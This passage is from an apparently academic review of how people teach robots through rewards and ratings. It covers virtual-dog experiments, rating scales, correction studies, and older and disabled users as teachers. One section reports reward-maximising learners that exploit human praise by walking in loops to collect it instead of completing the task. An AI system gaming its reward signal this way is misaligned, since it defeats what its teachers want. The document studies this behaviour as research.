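Here π* is a policy the teacher might want, h is the history of states, actions and feedback so far, and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(π*) is the learner's initial probability, before any feedback, that the teacher wants π*. Each later term is the probability of receiving feedback f for action a in state s if the teacher wanted π*.

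Suppose the drink arm considers two equally likely possibilities: its user wants the cup's handle towards her, or she wants it away from her. It assumes that she praises the right action nine times in ten and the wrong action one time in ten. If it turns the handle towards her and she praises it, the probability that she wants the handle there rises to 0.9. A second praise raises it to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99. If she then presses the wrong button, the probability falls back to 0.9 and the arm still turns the handle the right way. More praise makes the arm more certain of what she wants, but the arm gains nothing by repeating a cycle of actions to collect it.

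Positive reward cycles can therefore show whether teachers mean their feedback as an incentive or as a message. Only teachers who mean it as an incentive have a reason to avoid creating these cycles, or to remove them once a learner exploits one.

### Teaching virtual dogs

The researchers used a three-by-three grid of tiles. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach a house in the top right by walking up the left side and along the top, which takes at least four steps. The other four tiles are a garden it must not enter.

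In the first experiment, 39 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk each rated 24 single steps, covering every possible move on the grid. A different dog took each step, so nobody was responding to a dog's history. Participants rated the steps on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats. They also said whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of punishment and reward to nothing at all. The researchers counted a loop as a positive reward cycle only if that participant's answers implied that a dog would enjoy it, and 36 of the 39 participants had created at least one. One six-step loop, which went up the path and back through the garden, earned an average of +1.20 on a scale where praise was worth 0.5 and treats were worth 1.

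These loops formed even though people's rewards and punishments almost exactly balanced, with a mean of −0.03 over all moves. A teacher who praises correct steps and punishes wrong ones equally can still create a loop.

Participants used different schemes. Fifteen rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the message hypothesis predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house, and punished any step into the garden. Neither hypothesis had predicted this second scheme, under which a dog could keep earning rewards by walking back and forth along the path. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" before the rest.

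The researchers repeated the experiment with 80 people because the scale's mix of physical and verbal feedback could have confused the result. People might naturally see shocks and treats as incentives, but scolding and praise as messages. Half the participants used only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and half used only verbal feedback. In the physical group, 36 of 40 people created loops, compared with 35 of 40 in the verbal group.

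Teachers might still remove the loops as a dog improves. In the second set of experiments, people trained a single dog that followed a script and got better whatever they did. Participants rated the dog as at least slightly responsive to their feedback, so the deception worked. They also judged its ability well, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.95 with its scripted ability. After two days of perfect performance, the dog walked the six-step loop, and the 37 participants' feedback for the loop totaled +0.67 on average.

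A longer version, with 41 people, had seven perfect days before the loop. This time the average total was +0.19, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. Praise for the correct steps before the last one had fallen by about 0.05 a day but was still around 0.43. The signal shifted even though the dog did the same thing every day. The decline fits policy-dependent feedback, but MacGlashan and colleagues' advantage formula predicts no praise for a dog that always does the right thing, and people were still giving nearly the equivalent of a "good dog".

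### When the learner exploits the praise

The third set of experiments used learners that actually responded to feedback. Each of its three versions had 180 participants, divided among six algorithms. Four algorithms maximised reward, two by trial and error and two by planning ahead with a map of the grid. The other two treated feedback as a message and used Bayes' rule as above. Participants had ten "days" of at most ten steps each to train their learner, and expected a bonus if it performed well on its own afterwards. In the first version the dog made a random move 20% of the time, and in the second it made none. In the third the learner was a four-year-old boy called Alex, whom participants had to teach to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

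Participants generally taught all the learners to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at teaching the whole task to the two that treated feedback as a message. The reward-maximising learners tended to walk around on the path, collecting praise, without entering the house. In all three versions, people had less success with the learners that planned ahead than with those that learned by trial and error. Knox and Stone's experiments had also shown that a learner that is better at maximising reward can be worse at the task.

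All six algorithms learned the task in the time available when a simulated teacher rewarded the dog well for reaching the house and punished backward steps and garden tiles. Human teachers didn't give feedback this way, and they didn't change strategy when the learner exploited their praise. Teachers with reward-maximising learners cut their rewards for intermediate steps no more than other teachers did. In the first version, they gave slightly larger rewards to the learners that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting praise.

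This seems to conflict with Knox and Stone's finding that most teachers of far-sighted robots switched to mainly negative reward. But Ho and colleagues measured adaptation by the rewards for the three correct steps before the last one, so their measure would miss harsher punishment of wrong steps. In both studies, any adjustments people made were usually too small to remove the loops.

The experiments are strong evidence that people don't use feedback purely as an incentive. They don't show that people always use it as a message, and Ho and colleagues accept that teachers may mix the two. None of the participants believed they were teaching a robot. A user might expect a robot to understand less than a dog or a child, and reward it differently.

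### When the teacher stops responding

Whether a learner treats feedback as an incentive or as a message also affects what it does when the feedback stops. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. The student keeps writing them after he graduates and the mentor stops reading his work. A learner that only maximised praise would have no reason to continue, because the sentences no longer earn any.

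They cite the Cobot work as evidence that machines trained by human reward often unlearn what people first taught them. Habituation could cause the same problem in an assistive robot. Suppose the arm has learned to deliver the cup with the handle towards its user, and its predicted reward for doing so is 1. She is satisfied and stops pressing the button. If the software treats silence as a reward of zero and has a step size of 0.1, ten silent deliveries reduce the prediction to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the arm may then predict a higher reward for presenting the cup another way. The original TAMER avoids this by not updating when the teacher is silent.

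Sophie's Kitchen does not show whether people habituate to giving feedback, because each player finishes the game in one sitting. Someone who is handed a drink by the same robot arm every day has much longer to tire of rating it.

### Consistent marks that teach different lessons

Two teachers can want the same thing and still mark the same attempt differently. Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, studied this with the card game Set, in which a player looks among twelve cards for three that make a set. Every card has a number, a shape, a colour and a fill, and three cards make a set if each of these features is either the same on all three or different on all three. Each board in the study contained exactly one set.

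A wrong answer can be close because it includes some of the three correct cards (call this number c) or because it satisfies the matching rule on some of the four features (call this number f). These numbers vary independently, so a robot can pick two correct cards and a third that breaks the rule on every feature.

Thirty-six people watched a Stretch, a mobile robot with an arm, point to its choices on eight boards, and rated each choice from 1 to 10. The robot made the same prearranged mistakes for everyone, and participants could see the right answer. They agreed about correct choices, which averaged 9.87, but their ratings of mistakes varied widely, with a mean of 4.20 and a standard deviation of 2.36.

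The researchers fitted a formula to each person's marks, with a constant, a weight for c and a weight for f. The formulas accounted for 84% of the variation in a person's marks on average, so most people were fairly consistent. The marks depended detectably on c alone for nine people, on f alone for seven, and on both for 20. The weights had no apparent connection to how much a person knew about machine learning.

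Suppose one teacher, Anna, gives a mark of 1 + 3c, where c is the number of correct cards the robot picks, and another, Ben, gives 1 + 2f, where f is the number of features it satisfies. If the robot picks two correct cards but satisfies no features, Anna gives it 7 and Ben gives it 1. If it picks no correct cards but satisfies three features, Anna gives it 1 and Ben gives it 7. They disagree even though both want the robot to find the set and neither has made a mistake.

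Georgiou and colleagues next used each person's formula to mark many more moves, and trained a separate machine-learning model on each set of marks. Some models learned the game significantly better than others. The difference came from the marking schemes themselves, because marks generated by a formula aren't affected by wrong key presses or changes of mind. Familiarity with machine learning, artificial intelligence or Set made no significant difference to how well a person's scheme worked.

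Consistent marks are ones the software can learn to predict, but they must also help the robot find the right action. Suppose the drink arm's user gives 1 out of 10 to every failed delivery. Her marks are consistent, but the arm can't learn from them that stopping just short of her lips was better than dropping the cup. Another user might mark failed deliveries by how smoothly the arm moved, and the arm would then learn to move smoothly while still failing to deliver the drink. Collecting more marks from either user wouldn't help, because averaging them would only estimate the same unhelpful scoring more accurately.

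Pooling feedback from several teachers can also cause problems. If the robot averages Anna's and Ben's marks, both of the wrong answers above get a 4, so the robot can't tell them apart. If it records the marks without noting who gave them, they look inconsistent. An assistive robot rated by both its user and their carers could face these problems every day.

### Thumbs up or marks out of ten

Many designers let people teach a robot only by marking its behavior good or bad, partly because ratings on a scale vary so much. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) argue in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* that such ratings, called scalar feedback, have potential as a teaching signal. Unlike a single thumbs down, a rating can distinguish a near miss from a complete failure, or record that a delivery was better than yesterday's but still not good enough.

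Scalar ratings vary more from person to person than some other numerical judgments. *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024) compares them with ratings of how much of the task the robot has completed so far. Researchers collected both kinds of rating from 34 people, and excluded two who had answered 100 every time. The standard deviation between people averaged 25.5 for scalar ratings and 11.6 for progress ratings. A cut-off of 90 on the final progress rating also identified every failed attempt. People may find it easier to agree on how much of a task is done than on how well the robot is doing it. But the study had no independent measure of progress, so it shows agreement rather than accuracy. It also compares different people, so it provides little evidence about whether one person would give the same rating twice.

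A binary scale doesn't remove these differences and may exaggerate them. Suppose two carers would rate a clumsy delivery 4 and 6 out of 10. They nearly agree, but if each presses thumbs up only for anything above 5, the software receives −1 from one and +1 from the other.

Very fine rating scales may add little. In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, participants used a continuous slider, but 79% of their responses fell on or next to its five labelled points. The later experiments with responsive learners replaced the slider with five buttons. Georgiou and colleagues' participants used about seven of their ten marks on average. The benefit of a finer scale also depends on the algorithm, since weak praise can count against an action in TAMER but not in COACH.

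### Good robots get stricter supervision

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a robot's past performance affects how people correct it. Sixty people supervised a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes into matching holes, and they could grab the arm and guide it at any time. They gave corrections rather than rewards, but many algorithms treat a lack of correction as approval, so the same question arises of what it means when people give no feedback.

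Each person supervised 64 attempts. Half of the participants supervised a competent robot that was set to succeed in 75% of attempts, and the other half supervised one set to succeed in 25%. The researchers also varied legibility, or how early an observer can tell where the arm is going. Some arms exaggerated their movements to make the target obvious, some took the most efficient route, and some set off towards the wrong hole.

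The researchers expected people to trust a competent robot and therefore to miss more of its mistakes. They found the reverse.

| | Less competent robot | More competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Planned failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Planned successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

People also stepped in sooner with the competent robot, unless its movements were illegible. When the arm exaggerated its movements, they stepped in with 16% of its planned route remaining, compared with 4% for the less competent robot. Legibility had no significant effect on how often people made the wrong decision. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect a lot from a robot that usually succeeds and react to the first sign of trouble, but give a poor robot the benefit of the doubt. Similarly, people in MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment were stricter with a dog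 that had behaved well before.

The results are less clear on when a designer can safely treat silence as approval. The researchers report that 7.1% of the competent robot's uncorrected attempts were planned failures, compared with 4.1% for the less competent robot, and they advise against treating silence as approval when someone is supervising a competent robot. These figures are hard to reconcile with the table. The less competent robot planned to fail 48 times in 64, and people let about 5.4 of those failures pass, along with about 15.7 of its 16 successes. On that calculation, about a quarter of its uncorrected attempts were failures, compared with about 1% for the competent robot. If the rates in the table are right, silence is much less reliable when the robot is less competent, which is also when it most needs correcting.

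People also missed more necessary corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, perhaps because they were still learning what to expect. A robot that learned equally from every attempt would therefore rely on its teacher's least reliable feedback at the start.

Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues found in *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) that people spent longer teaching robots that made errors, and gave them more detailed feedback on particular parts of the robots' movements. Errors could also influence which kind of feedback people chose. These findings are compatible with Wang and colleagues' results, because a teacher may let small faults pass and still work hard on a large one.

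In *Towards Better Robot Learners*, Candon (2025) assumes that how people want to work with a robot can change within a single interaction. Software would struggle to distinguish such a change from a change in the teacher's strictness using feedback alone.

### Reasons behind a signal, or behind silence

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the kind of feedback people could give. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) instead asked people how they would teach if they could do it any way they liked. Thirty-four people watched videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning. One robot cleaned a room, and the other, an arm in an elderly-care setting, had to push a box of medication within a patient's reach. After each of the six videos, participants wrote how they would help the robot learn, which produced 204 answers.

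The researchers sorted the answers into a framework called TOSS, for triggers, objectives, signals and strategies. A trigger is the behaviour that makes a teacher want to step in, and an objective is what she hopes to change. The signal is how she communicates it, and the strategy is her overall approach.

Evaluative feedback was one of five kinds of signal. People also wanted to correct the robot, demonstrate the task, give it information such as a map of the room, or deliberately hold back. Some did not want to coach the robot at all and instead proposed adding a sensor or a gripper, or removing some of the vases to make the task easier. A person with two buttons can't express any of this. If she thinks the arm needs a better camera, she can only press −1, and the software will apply the penalty to whatever movement the arm was making at the time.

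TOSS also separates two standards that teachers use. Some comments compared the robot with its own earlier behaviour, such as praise for its improved aim, while others judged it against the task, such as a complaint that it had failed even to touch the box. In the virtual dog experiment described earlier, people seemed to use both standards. A teacher who switches between them could praise a push of the medication box for being better than the last one and criticise the same push for missing the target.

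People also gave different reasons for silence. Some would have given no feedback because the robot had mastered the task, and others because they wanted it to explore. One wrote, "I have reached the end of my wisdom." An algorithm that always treats silence as approval would be right about the first group but would wrongly count the last person's despair as approval.

Hilpert and colleagues propose that TOSS could make simulated teachers more realistic. These are often just programs that give the right answer with a fixed error rate. They have not yet built such a teacher or shown that the framework predicts what a person will do next. One investigator did the main coding, although senior researchers reviewed it and a workshop of 26 people checked the framework. The answers also describe what people thought they would do, which may differ from what they would do with a robot in front of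 them.

### Who took part, and whether the robot learned

Most participants were much younger than the people assistive robots are meant for. Georgiou and colleagues' participants had a mean age of 25.8, and 27 of the 36 were students. Wang and colleagues' group came from a university community and had a mean age of 27.5. They also had to be able to stand for up to an hour, which would exclude many users of a wheelchair-mounted arm. Hilpert and colleagues recruited a wider range of ages, from 19 to 65, but did not list a need for care among their screening criteria. None of these experiments studied how pain, tremor or memory loss affects feedback.

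Many of the learners in these experiments were not learning. Georgiou and colleagues told participants that the robot would not change during the session, while Wang and colleagues told theirs that the robot was learning when it was following a plan. Ho and colleagues' dog improved according to a script, and Hilpert and colleagues' robots were recordings. Scripts have the advantage that everyone sees the same behaviour, so any difference in feedback must come from the people. But they prevent teachers from discovering that their feedback isn't working, and in Sophie's Kitchen that discovery was enough to make people abandon one kind of reward altogether. The learners that did respond to feedback, in Sophie's Kitchen and in Ho and colleagues' last set of experiments, existed only on a screen, and nobody depended on them for physical help.

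## Studies of older and disabled people as teachers of robots

Few researchers have asked older people to teach a robot, and most of those who did had them teach by demonstration rather than by giving rewards. These studies help to establish whether older people can teach robots and what makes it difficult. But an algorithm that learns from a user's approval depends on how she rates the robot's behaviour and whether her ratings stay consistent over time. The evidence on such ratings is mostly indirect. It comes from people who rated exercise robots, watched videos or pressed keys in psychology experiments, and few of these studies chose participants because they had a disability.

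### Guiding an arm by hand

For *Older Adults' Expectations, Experiences, and Preferences in Programming Physical Robot Assistance*, Ajaykumar, Pineda and Huang (2023) took a robot arm into homes around Baltimore. They recruited 12 people, used the first session as a pilot, and analysed data from the other 11 participants, who were aged 67 to 94. Participants first described their ideal robot helper while the arm was out of sight. They then chose a household job, such as dusting, and programmed the arm to do it. They mainly used kinesthetic teaching, in which a person moves the arm through the task by hand while software records the movement. Each visit lasted 1.5 to 2.5 hours.

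The researchers found that people's experience of the programming depended on age-related changes in their abilities, their familiarity with other automated devices, their ideas about how the robot worked, the appeal of programming as mental exercise, and the possibility of sharing the job with someone else.

After the pilot, Ajaykumar and colleagues excluded anyone whose restricted mobility might prevent them from moving the robot arm. None of the participants reported a cognitive condition, and on average they rated their physical impairment at 2 on a scale from 1 (good health) to 5 (complete impairment). The study therefore provides evidence about fairly fit older people rather than those most likely to need such an arm.

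Hedlund-Botti, Seelam and colleagues compared older and younger adults who taught a robot by demonstration (*Developing Design Guidelines for Older Adults with Robot Learning from Demonstration*, 2024). The older adults were significantly more critical of the robot's performance and found the teaching process less usable.

The harsher criticism has at least two possible explanations. Older teachers may apply a stricter standard to the same behaviour. A learning algorithm would then receive lower ratings from them but could still identify which action they liked best. Or the robots they taught may have learned less because the teaching process was harder for them to use, and their criticism was accurate. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by asking both age groups to rate the same recordings of a robot.

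In experiments where assistive robots made deliberate mistakes while bathing or feeding people, older adults (median age 83) lost less trust in the robots than younger adults (median age 26) did. The older group tended to judge the robot on things unrelated to its performance. This may be consistent with older people being harsher critics in other studies, because trust differs from a rating of performance and these people were receiving help rather than teaching. But if a user forgives spills because she finds a feeding arm pleasant, her approval hardly changes when the arm makes a mistake, so the arm can learn little from her feedback.

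A low rating on the first day may also reflect unfamiliarity rather than a lasting preference. Ajaykumar and colleagues cite interviews in which older adults were generally not open to kinesthetic teaching because they expected it to be hard work, but also research suggesting that people's opinions of robot programming may improve once they try it. The researchers visited each household for a single session, so they couldn't measure repeatability, which is how closely a person's later ratings of the same behaviour agree with her earlier ones.

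### Carers as teachers

Some older people think programming a robot should be a carer's responsibility, according to earlier work that Ajaykumar and colleagues cite. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to study carers as they teach a robot over three visits to a research house at Georgia Tech. The researchers intend to recruit doctors, nurses and therapists who care for older adults, as well as relatives, friends and neighbours who see an older person at least once a month. The paper reports no results.

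Participants will guide a pair of robot arms by hand. On the first visit, one group will practise dividing tasks into reusable skills and watch videos of an expert doing it. The other group will skip this visit. Both groups will then teach the robot with automated help, including an AI model's comments on their plan and an augmented reality preview of the robot's movements. On the last visit, participants will invent their own tasks.

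The researchers plan to measure how much of each task the robot completes, as well as workload, trust and usability. They will also measure the absolute difference between how well teachers think the robot performs and how well it actually performs. This should show how accurately carers judge the robot, but not whether they overestimate or underestimate it. The direction matters because a carer who overestimates the robot may praise behaviour that needs correcting. If the robot completes 50% of a task, a carer who estimates 80% gets the same score as one who estimates 20%, although the first would probably praise the robot too much and the second too little.

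The plan has other limits as a test of carers' feedback. The group that watches the expert also gets an extra visit's practice, which the researchers intend to allow for in their statistics. The tasks differ between visits, except that the first two visits both begin with stacking plastic boxes. Comparing each carer's two attempts at stacking would give some idea of how repeatable their demonstrations are, but not their ratings. The study's research questions do not include this comparison, but the researchers plan to publish the recordings, so someone else could make it.

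Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues came closer to studying interactive shaping in *Impacts of Robot Learning on User Attitude and Behavior*. They compared several ways a robot might learn a skill, including interactive reinforcement learning, and asked whether care partners saw the robot differently from the general population. People's trust depended on how successful they thought the robot was rather than on how it had learned. The study measured people's opinions of a learning robot, so it doesn't show how accurately a carer would reward one.

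Anyone who teaches a robot on a user's behalf also has to guess what the user wants. *Learning-Enabled Robotic Assistive Support* (Raghunath, Pereyda and colleagues, 2020) compared older and younger adults' opinions of a robot that helps with daily activities. The younger adults overestimated how much older adults would want one. These younger adults were not necessarily carers, and someone who helps the same person every day may guess better. Still, the result is a reason to check a carer's ratings against the user's own before substituting one for the other.

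### The coaching people liked and the coaching that worked

Even the user's own preferences may be a poor guide to what helps her. Kaushik, Hata and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Choosing Robot Feedback Style to Optimize Human Exercise Performance*, using Quori, a robot that coached people through bicep curls and lateral raises, which people can do sitting down. Software tracked each person's shoulder and elbow angles with a camera and compared every repetition with recordings of good form and of common mistakes. Repetitions that weren't close enough to any recording counted as bad form.

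The robot had two coaching styles, firm and encouraging. When someone was going too slowly, the firm coach said, "Try to speed up", while the encouraging coach said, "Nice job, can you speed up a little on the next few?" The encouraging coach also reacted more strongly to success and looked less sad about mistakes.

Twenty-nine people took part, ten of them aged 65 or older. The data for 19 participants came from an earlier laboratory study, where the mean age was 28.5. The researchers then recruited ten more, with a mean age of 77.4, and eight of these exercised at an assisted living facility in Pittsburgh. Everyone did one round of exercise with each style, and after each round they rated the robot on eight qualities, such as friendliness and competence.

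Kaushik and colleagues took a person's preferred style to be the one with the higher average rating, and the style that worked best to be the one with the higher percentage of correct repetitions. They counted small differences as ties.

| | Preferred firm | Preferred encouraging | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performed best with firm | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Performed best with encouraging | 5 | 2 | 2 |
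| Performed equally with both | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Preference matched performance for only seven people (1 + 2 + 4). If the two were unrelated, we would expect about ten matches from the totals in this table, so the ratings did not help identify the best style. Of the ten people who had both a clear preference and a clear best style, seven performed best with the style they had rated lower.

Asking people directly didn't work much better. Before the exercise began, eight of the ten participants in the newer study said they would prefer the encouraging style, but four of those eight performed best with the firm coach. Overall, three people named the style that worked best for them, four named the opposite one, and three performed equally well with both. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that people may have had little experience of exercise or of these styles, or may have chosen according to what they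 thought they preferred.

Age also seemed to matter. Six of the ten people aged 65 or over performed best with the firm coach, compared with three of the 19 younger people, and the researchers report a statistically significant difference between the age groups. However, most of the older people exercised at the assisted living facility and the younger ones in a laboratory, so the setting may explain some of the difference.

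Each person's best style might also have been different on another day. One participant did 52.6% of repetitions correctly with the firm coach and 68.4% with the encouraging one. Those percentages match 10 and 13 correct repetitions out of 19, a difference of only three. If the repetitions are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 16 percentage points, roughly as large as the difference itself. Kaushik and colleagues describe this participant as performing about equally with both styles, but other participants' rounds were short too. A second round with each style would have shown how many of the mismatches were due to chance.

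A mismatch also doesn't prove that the person's preference was mistaken. In the surveys, users rated whether the robot was kind, pleasant and intelligent, not whether it improved their curls. A user may reasonably accept slightly worse form to have a coach she likes, especially if she would otherwise stop exercising. The problem arises when the designer treats her approval as a measure of her form.

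### Learning from form instead of approval

Kaushik and colleagues proposed using measured exercise form as the reward, rather than having a person give it. They chose a contextual bandit, an algorithm that observes the situation, picks one of several actions, and learns only from the reward that immediately follows. The situation was how tired the person seemed, the action was a coaching style, and the reward was 1 if the next repetition had good form and 0 if it didn't.

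The researchers first tested the bandit on a simulated exerciser with five possible coaching styles, from very firm to very encouraging. The probability of a correct repetition after style a, at fatigue level f, was

p(a,f) = p(a) × (1 − d × f × e(a)).

Here p(a) is the probability when the person is fresh, and f is 0, 0.3 or 0.6 for low, moderate or high fatigue. The number d sets how much fatigue affects performance overall, and e(a) sets how much that effect varies with coaching style. In the most complicated test, d was 0.5. Very firm coaching had p = 0.8 and e = 4, while very encouraging coaching had p = 0.3 and e = −2. A fresh exerciser therefore did much better with the very firm coach. At high fatigue, the probability rose to 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.48 with the very encouraging coach and fell to 0.05, the minimum the researchers allowed, with the very firm coach.

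The bandit had 200 repetitions to learn this. Its average reward was 0.64 when it was given the fatigue level and 0.45 when it wasn't. In an easier test, where fatigue had no effect, it chose the best style for 77% of repetitions. These results show that the algorithm can find a pattern like the one its designers put in, but not whether real people get better or worse in this way as they tire.

The researchers then ran the bandit on the recordings of the 29 participants. For each repetition, they gave it the person's estimated fatigue, and it chose a style. They then trained it on the recorded outcome, which often came from a repetition with the other style. They scored each choice by the person's overall success rate with the chosen style. If someone did 80% of repetitions correctly with the firm coach and 70% with the encouraging one, each choice of the encouraging coach scored 0.7, even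 if the recorded repetition used the firm coach.

By this measure, the bandit's expected score was higher than the actual score for 19 of the 29 people. It was 25% higher for one participant, whose success rate was 37.5% with the firm coach and 85.7% with the encouraging one. For the other ten people it was lower, by at most 7%, usually because the two styles worked about equally well for them and there were too few repetitions to tell which was better.

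This test is fairly easy to pass. The actual scores came from one round with each style, so the bandit was compared with a coach that used each style about half the time, not with one that asked people to try both styles once and then kept the better one. For the participant with the largest gap, always using the encouraging style would have scored 85.7%, slightly more than the expected score for the bandit, which chose that style 96.7% of the time.

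The scoring method also gave a style the same credit at every level of fatigue, so it couldn't show any benefit from changing style as a person tired, which was the main reason for including fatigue in the bandit's input. For the 19 people in the earlier study, the researchers had no heart-rate data and assumed that everyone was fresh for the first 90% of each set and moderately tired after that. Nobody exercised with a robot controlled by the bandit. Kaushik and colleagues planned a live comparison with a coach that doesn't adapt, and also wanted to learn how people would feel about a coach that put their performance first.

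### Ratings that depend on something else

People can sincerely rate something other than what the software was built to measure. In *Older Adults' Preferences for Feedback Cadence from an Exercise Coach Robot*, Kaushik and Simmons (2026) asked 100 people over 60 to watch videos of a robot coaching someone else. The robot gave spoken feedback at a low, medium or high rate and reacted with its face and body at one of three rates. After each video, participants rated the two kinds of feedback separately for qualities such as clarity, timeliness and helpfulness.

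When the robot spoke more often, people rated its expressions and movements as clearer and better timed. How often it made these silent expressions and movements also affected how well timed people thought its speech was. A robot coach that learned about its speech and its movements from separate ratings like these might change how it moved because people liked how often it spoke.

The study's design explains part of this effect. The robot always accompanied its speech with a matching expression and movement, so more speech also meant more movement. The researchers never combined a high rate of speech with a lower rate of silent reactions, so it is hard to know whether people were responding to the speech or the movement. Each person also saw only one video of each combination, so Kaushik and Simmons could not check whether anyone would rate the same combination consistently.

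High ratings can also be hard to interpret. *Examining Engagement and Motivation in a Conversational Robotic Exercise Coach* describes a test with ten people aged 59 and above, in which participants with low motivation to exercise still rated the sessions highly. The paper takes this as a sign that an engaging robot can make exercise more enjoyable. That may be right, but people might also give high ratings out of politeness to the researchers who brought the robot, and the ratings alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

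People who are new to robots have little to compare one with, and their answers may change once it stops being a novelty. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) compares a robot that holds a two-way conversation with versions that communicate less. Its 18 participants were aged 74 to 90, only two had any experience with autonomous robots, and each completed every task in a single session.

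Unlike random error, polite approval pushes the reward in one direction. Suppose the drink arm's user presses +1 after every good delivery, but also after 60% of bad ones because she doesn't want to seem ungrateful. If she presses −1 after the rest, bad deliveries earn an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. TAMER can still learn that good deliveries are better, since they earn +1, but a far-sighted arm can collect approval by repeating bad deliveries.

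Older people may also react differently to the robot's own praise and criticism. In experiments with healthy adults aged 18 to 35 and 50 to 84, both groups responded faster when a quick key press could earn a positive reaction or avoid a negative one. But the older group found videos of negative reactions less unpleasant, rating them −3.7 on average on a scale from −10 to +10, while the younger group rated them −6.4. The participants were receiving feedback, so the experiments don't show how they would give it to a robot. They do suggest that Quori's frown might bother an older exerciser less than a younger one, which would fit with more of the older exercisers performing best with the firm coach.

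### Errors of judgement, expression and input

Botti (2024), in *Improving Learning from Demonstration in Real-World Scenarios*, lists unskilled teaching and communication errors as separate obstacles for robots that learn from people. When users teach by giving rewards, it helps to distinguish three sources of error. A user makes an error of judgement if she misjudges what the robot did, for example because she didn't see a spill. She makes an error of expression if she sees the spill but approves anyway out of politeness. She makes an input error if she means to press −1 but the software records +1, perhaps because of a tremor.

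Measuring how often the final signal is correct doesn't reveal which kind of error caused the problem. Suppose one user misjudges 5% of deliveries and presses the wrong button 20% of the time. Her signal is correct when she gets both steps right, or when a wrong press happens to cancel a wrong judgement. If the two kinds of error are independent, her reliability is

C = 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77.

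Another user who misjudges 20% of deliveries and presses the wrong button 5% of the time also has a reliability of 0.77. Perfect buttons would raise the first user's reliability to 0.95 but the second user's only to 0.80. A designer who knew only that C was 0.77 couldn't tell whether new buttons were worth buying.

Slow movement causes a different kind of input error. *Investigating age related decline in sensorimotor control* used robot-based tasks to compare younger and older adults. The older adults generally moved more slowly, used less force and took longer to start responding, although some performed as well as the younger adults. Such delays matter when using TAMER because it relies on the timing of each signal.

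For example, suppose the drink arm tilts the cup for 0.3 seconds and then pauses. The user dislikes the tilt, but because her hand is weak, she presses −1 only 1.2 seconds after it began. If the software assumes a delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, as Nexi's did, it applies the −1 to whatever the arm was doing between 0.4 and 1.0 seconds after the tilt began. The arm was pausing then, so the software penalizes only the pause. The user judged correctly and pressed the right button, but if she is always this slow, the same mistake will happen every time.

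Age alone may not cause delays this long. In the experiments with positive and negative reactions, participants first had to press a key as soon as they saw a target. The older adults were only about 50 milliseconds slower on average, which would hardly affect software that allows for a range of 600 milliseconds. But pressing a key in a laboratory is probably much easier than reaching for a button from a wheelchair with a weak arm.

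Illness can affect each stage, and some of its effects change over time. In Parkinson's disease, a user's movements may become slower and stiffer as a dose of medication wears off. If she eats breakfast soon after a dose and lunch just before the next, her presses may be reliable at breakfast and unreliable at lunch, and an average of the two would describe neither meal well. If she wants the same thing at both meals, this is an inconsistent signal. If she also needs smaller sips when she is stiff, what she wants has changed too, and the software has to distinguish that change from wrong presses.

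Dementia can affect judgement more directly, with effects that depend on the algorithm. COACH assumes that the teacher compares each action with what the robot usually does. A user who can't remember the previous delivery can't make that comparison, so she may keep praising the same kind of delivery long after the arm has learned to do better. Her feedback could suit TAMER, which assumes that the teacher's standard is fixed. But if her alertness varies, as it does in some kinds of dementia, she may approve of a delivery in the morning and not notice an identical one in the afternoon. These effects are inferred from the algorithms' assumptions, and none of the robot studies described here tested them by asking people with dementia or Parkinson's disease to rate the same behaviour twice.

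### Whether the fault lies with the person or the controls

One objection is that calling disabled users noisy teachers blames them for badly designed equipment. If a woman with a tremor keeps pressing the wrong button, the buttons may be too small or too close together. If so, software that gives her presses less weight would reduce her control over the robot without fixing the buttons.

Some of the evidence supports this objection. According to *Investigating age related decline in sensorimotor control*, the differences between younger and older adults were larger when the scoring encouraged people to move quickly. An interface that demands quick responses could therefore make older users look less capable than they are. Results from the simple key-press test also support the objection. Average response times were longer in one of the two experiments than in the other, by about 120 milliseconds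 for younger adults and about 115 milliseconds for older adults. Both gaps are more than twice the difference between the age groups. Different people took part in the two experiments, so the equipment is only one possible cause, but a designer who compared users across two such set-ups could easily mistake a difference between the set-ups for one between the people.

In their study of kinesthetic teaching, Ajaykumar and colleagues had to exclude people who couldn't move the robot's arm, though some of them could presumably have told a good delivery from a bad one and said so. Seelam, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues treated the interface as a possible obstacle. In *Interface Design for Learning from Demonstration with Older Adults*, they tested the usability of their controls with older adults before carrying out the full teaching study they proposed.

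People may also need more time than a single session allows. *Give it Time* describes 11 older adults of varying cognitive abilities who met seven times over six months to help design a robot that would guide conversations about photographs. As they became more confident and knowledgeable, they gave suggestions that designers could act on. The participants were giving design advice, so the study doesn't show that their ratings would have been consistent. But it is a good reason not to assume that someone who gives confused answers on the first day will always do so.

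The objection doesn't account for everything. Older adults were still slower on average than younger ones when both used the same equipment. Better buttons also wouldn't have resolved the mismatches that Kaushik and colleagues found between preference and performance, because those came from survey answers and exercise form rather than mistaken presses. Nor would they stop a user from praising a bad delivery out of politeness.

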